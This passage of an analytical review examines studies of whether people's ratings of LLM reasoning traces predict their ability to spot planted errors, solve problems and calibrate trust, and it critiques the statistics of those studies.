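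The tests on the six statements are also hard to reconcile. If they compared whole-number ratings, the U of 161 for raw against rule-built traces implies that at least 37% of the raw traces' interpretability ratings were 5s, because nearly all the rule-built traces' ratings were 5s and only another 5 can tie a 5. But the U of 74.5 for the comparison with summaries implies that at most 24% were. So it is unclear whether most readers were lukewarm about raw traces or some liked them and others strongly disliked them.

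The main finding holds despite these problems. Raw traces had the worst average on all six statements and all three workload questions, and they scored at least 0.8 points below the next lowest text on every statement. Correcting a few U values is unlikely to reverse differences that large. The exact p-values are unreliable, and so is the ACL version's claim that raw traces imposed a higher workload "across all comparisons", although the averages are consistent with it.

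The ranking of the other three texts is less certain. The published tests compare raw traces with each of the other three, but don't compare those three with one another. Rule-built traces scored 4.56 and summaries 4.55 on "I understood the reasoning followed by the model". The claim that users found rule-built traces the most interpretable is therefore based only on averages, some of them nearly equal.

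The results also do not establish that raw traces failed in four separate ways, because the significant differences on all four properties could be one finding measured four times. Anyone with the original forms, which contain 30 ratings from each participant, could calculate the correlations within each group and correct the tests.

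## Ratings compared with error detection, task performance and trust

Even if the four ratings capture only one overall impression, they would still be useful if the traces people like also help them catch mistakes or decide when to believe the model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early reason to doubt this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people 24 photos of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer each time and was wrong on a quarter of the photos. Sixty-five participants saw explanations. For half of the photos, the explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and for the other half they showed four meals it considered similar.

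When participants compared the two AIs, 63% preferred the one that gave lists, 65% trusted it more and 68% found it more helpful. When the AI was right, participants did about equally well with either explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% of the time with the lists. The photos could make a mistake obvious, as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that checking a list took more effort, so people went along with the AI.

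Participants also rated the statement "I understand how the AI made this recommendation", which closely resembles the interpretability statement in the four-rating study. Their ratings did not differ between the two kinds of explanation. People who saw no explanation averaged 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for those who saw one.

A performance test can also mislead if it uses the wrong task. In a separate experiment, 183 people used the explanations to predict the AI's decision, as in a simulatability test. They predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation, and this time 62% preferred the similar meals. The prediction test did not reveal that one kind was better for catching errors.

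### Finding the mistake

Lim and colleagues brought this comparison to reasoning traces. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats:

- **Direct answer:** the prompt does not ask for reasoning, though the output still had steps that could contain an error.
- **Plain step-by-step:** the prompt adds "Let's think step by step."
- **Several chains:** the model solves the problem five times and takes the majority answer.
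- **Plan-and-Solve:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Least-to-Most:** the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Buffer of Thoughts:** the model finds a general template for that type of problem and applies it.

The researchers kept 27 of 140 candidate problems, all of which GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. Nine were school arithmetic problems, nine were questions that require combining facts from several texts, and nine were puzzles that test skills such as logic and reasoning about dates. The researchers then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces for nine of these problems.

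Each of the 50 participants worked on three problems of one type and saw all six formats for each problem, in random order. They answered questions about the structure of the reasoning on one problem, marked the step that contained an error or said there was none on another, and rated the traces on the remaining one. At the end they chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs, which Lim and colleagues call their preference, though five people saw no difference.

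| Format | Preference | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located | Reliance (1–5) | Interpretability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% (13 of 50) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% (11 of 50) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Least-to-Most | 22% (11 of 50) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 3.52 | 3.28 |
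| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% (7 of 50) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 3.54 | 3.08 |
| Direct answer | 6% (3 of 50) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Several chains | 0% (0 of 50) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 3.37 | 3.61 |

Plain step-by-step traces came first on every measure except preference, where Plan-and-Solve led. Lim and colleagues conclude that what people prefer differs from what helps them verify an answer.

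The divergence looks smaller in raw counts. Plan-and-Solve won by two votes. Its false-alarm rate was two and a half times that of the plain traces, but the gap was three answers, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about four times in ten. The evidence for a difference in locating errors is much stronger. The difference remains when the count includes errors for which the participant marked no step, which the published rates leave out. On that count, participants located 21 of 24 errors in plain traces and 12 of 24 in Plan-and-Solve traces.

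The simplest formats did not always do best either. Direct answers did poorly on locating errors, while Least-to-Most, which has a good deal of structure, did nearly as well as the plain traces. Plain traces and Least-to-Most also tied for second place in the vote. The most popular format was therefore not the one that performed best, but the order of preference was not the reverse of the order of performance.

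The interpretability rating matched the error test better than preference did, since the plain traces led on both the rating and the test. But the item was worded "How easy was it to understand this reasoning explanation?", which is closer to the comprehensibility rating in the four-rating study because it does not mention why the model gave its answer. The rating also did not fully match the error test, as Least-to-Most had the second-lowest interpretability rating but the second-highest rate of located errors. Splitting a problem into small questions may make the reasoning tedious to read but still make it easy to identify which part went wrong.

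Participants seem to have had a fair idea of which formats helped them with a specific task. When asked which format made it easiest to identify where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose Least-to-Most, 10 chose the plain traces and only five chose Plan-and-Solve. They had in fact located the most errors in the first two formats. Their answers to the general question about helpfulness did not reflect this.

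They were less sure which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement on this ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This fits the finding by Levy and colleagues that people cannot see which sentences in a trace influence others.

Fifty people is a small sample for six formats, and all were students in courses taught by the principal investigator. Students may try harder for their own teacher than a chatbot user would, and may be more used to checking worked solutions. The traces averaged about four steps, so errors were easier to find than in longer traces. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so they could learn the right solution from one trace and use it to find the error in another. On the questions about facts, only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts contained planted errors, so the test differed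 somewhat between formats.

### Steps designed for checking

A format made specifically for checking might work better than structure alone. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B divide its solutions to arithmetic problems into self-contained steps. Each step includes its goal, its assumptions and a partial result. The interface displays the steps separately, and clicking on part of a step highlights what that part depends on.

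Eighty people on Prolific each judged four solutions, two correct and two with mistakes the model had made itself. When participants thought a solution was wrong, they wrote a correction at the faulty step and the model redid the rest. One group read solutions with self-contained steps, and the other read ordinary step-by-step solutions.

| Measure | Self-contained steps (37 people) | Ordinary steps (43 people) |
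|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

Participants rated the self-contained steps significantly higher for ease and usefulness. They were less successful at checking and correcting with these steps, though neither difference was significant.

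The last row covers only people who had recognized at least one mistake. They made up 13 of the 37 people in the group with self-contained steps and 24 of the 43 in the other group, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the higher ratings is not much stronger. Schröppel tested the ratings only for an improvement, but used a stricter test for the performance measures, checking for a difference in either direction. Under the stricter test, the p-value for usefulness would be roughly 0.09.

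Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of the design. The model's output was about three times as long as an ordinary solution, partly because of formatting tags and partly because a self-contained step has to repeat its context. The two groups also read different solutions, so the mistakes in one set may have been harder to spot.

### Solving problems with a trace

When people use an AI to help with questions they are answering themselves, the obvious measure is how many they get right. For *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 Americans ten reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the law-school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI chat at least once per problem. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a short summary of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace, then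 could click a button to reveal the answer.

The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right only half the time, so anyone who copied every answer would score 5. After the last problem, participants estimated how many they had solved.

| Average result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
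| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

Summaries did not help people solve more problems, and the full-trace group did significantly worse than the other two. Participants seem not to have noticed, since all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, and within each group estimates correlated with scores at about 0.1. The full-trace group overestimated the most because its estimates were similar to the other groups' but its scores were lower.

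Participants' ratings of the reasoning did not indicate a problem either. They rated the full traces 78.6 out of 100 for usefulness and the summaries 75.1, but the difference was not significant. They thought the full traces matched the AI's final answer slightly better than the summaries did.

The full traces may not have caused the lower scores. The other two groups saw output from GPT-5, which does not reveal its raw trace, so the researchers used the smaller gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group. The two models were equally accurate on the ten problems, but they write differently. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the comparison between the summary and answer-only groups as the cleanest.

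Surprisingly, full traces made no significant difference to workload in this study, although raw traces were far more tiring than anything else in the four-rating study. The law-school problems were hard work in any case, and participants could skim the trace or ignore it, whereas readers in the four-rating study had little to do except read. In their written comments, about 35% of the full-trace group described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, while 21% described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's reasoning.

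### Trusting right answers and doubting wrong ones

Reliance means acting on an AI's answer, and trust is well calibrated when people rely on right answers and reject wrong ones. An average trust rating cannot measure calibration, because a person who trusts every answer will score high however often the AI is wrong. The reliance ratings in Lim and colleagues' table cannot measure it either, because they cover only traces that had no planted errors and led to correct answers, so higher reliance was always justified.

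Trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, full traces and summaries both significantly raised trust but not scores. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) took a chatbot's visible thinking time as a sign of effort, which affected how much they trusted its suggestions. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), a study of 68 people checking factual claims, correct reasoning increased trust, but so did wording that expressed certainty, which can also appear in incorrect reasoning.

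*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured calibration directly. Biswas and Kambhampati also worked on the four-rating study, which used several of the same kinds of text. High-school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly answered problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer. Each person saw eight problems and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The AI had answered half of the problems wrongly.

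Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw a raw R1 trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against it. Participants who saw some reasoning said whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, which is almost exactly what the interpretability statement measures.

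| Material shown with the answer | Said it helped (%) | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | All judgements correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not asked | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Raw R1 trace | 56.5 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary | 64.0 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 83.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

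Raw traces got the lowest rating, as they had in Bhambri and colleagues' study, yet people who saw them judged the answers as accurately as any other group. Readers found explanations that argued for the answer most helpful for understanding the AI, but these explanations led them to accept wrong answers most often.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative, raising acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures for raw traces do not support this. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing a raw trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points, while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 54%. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanations better, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers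 and fewer wrong ones, but the summaries did so too, by smaller margins. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements by only 25 people, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

In the individual ratings of raw traces, people accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they said the trace had helped, and 36% of the time otherwise. The published rates imply that the AI was right in about 55% of the cases where people said the trace had helped and 44% of the others. Readers' sense of understanding was therefore strongly related to whether they believed the answer but only weakly to whether it was right.

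### When a rating is the right measure

Ratings are still useful. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using them alongside performance measures, and suggest that preference and trust may predict whether people will attend to an explanation in real use. A trace that would expose an error doesn't help someone who won't read it, and an experiment that pays people to find mistakes in a trace cannot show whether they would open it in ordinary use.

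Some evidence suggests that many lay users would not read reasoning traces by choice. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, 19 of the 183 people with full traces described them as a burden, and one reported asking the AI to "dumb it down". Felder and colleagues observed that people given raw traces searched them for an answer to check, whereas those using the interactive displays looked over the whole process. Participants in the four-rating study also gave raw traces high workload ratings.

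A company with a working product can measure this more directly by counting how many users open the trace and how long they keep it open. Ratings are most useful before a product exists, or for finding out why readers gave up.

Ratings are also useful for choosing between formats that work equally well. When Lim and colleagues' participants tried to locate a planted error, they nearly always succeeded with both plain and Least-to-Most traces, but they found the plain ones much easier to understand, which is a sound reason to choose them. The choice is harder when a format also raises trust. Fernandes and colleagues' participants found the AI more interesting to use with summaries than without, and solved about as many problems, but they also trusted it more, although half of its answers were wrong.

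The four-rating questionnaire includes no question about whether people would have read the trace without being paid. It should include one if the ratings are meant to predict whether people will read traces.
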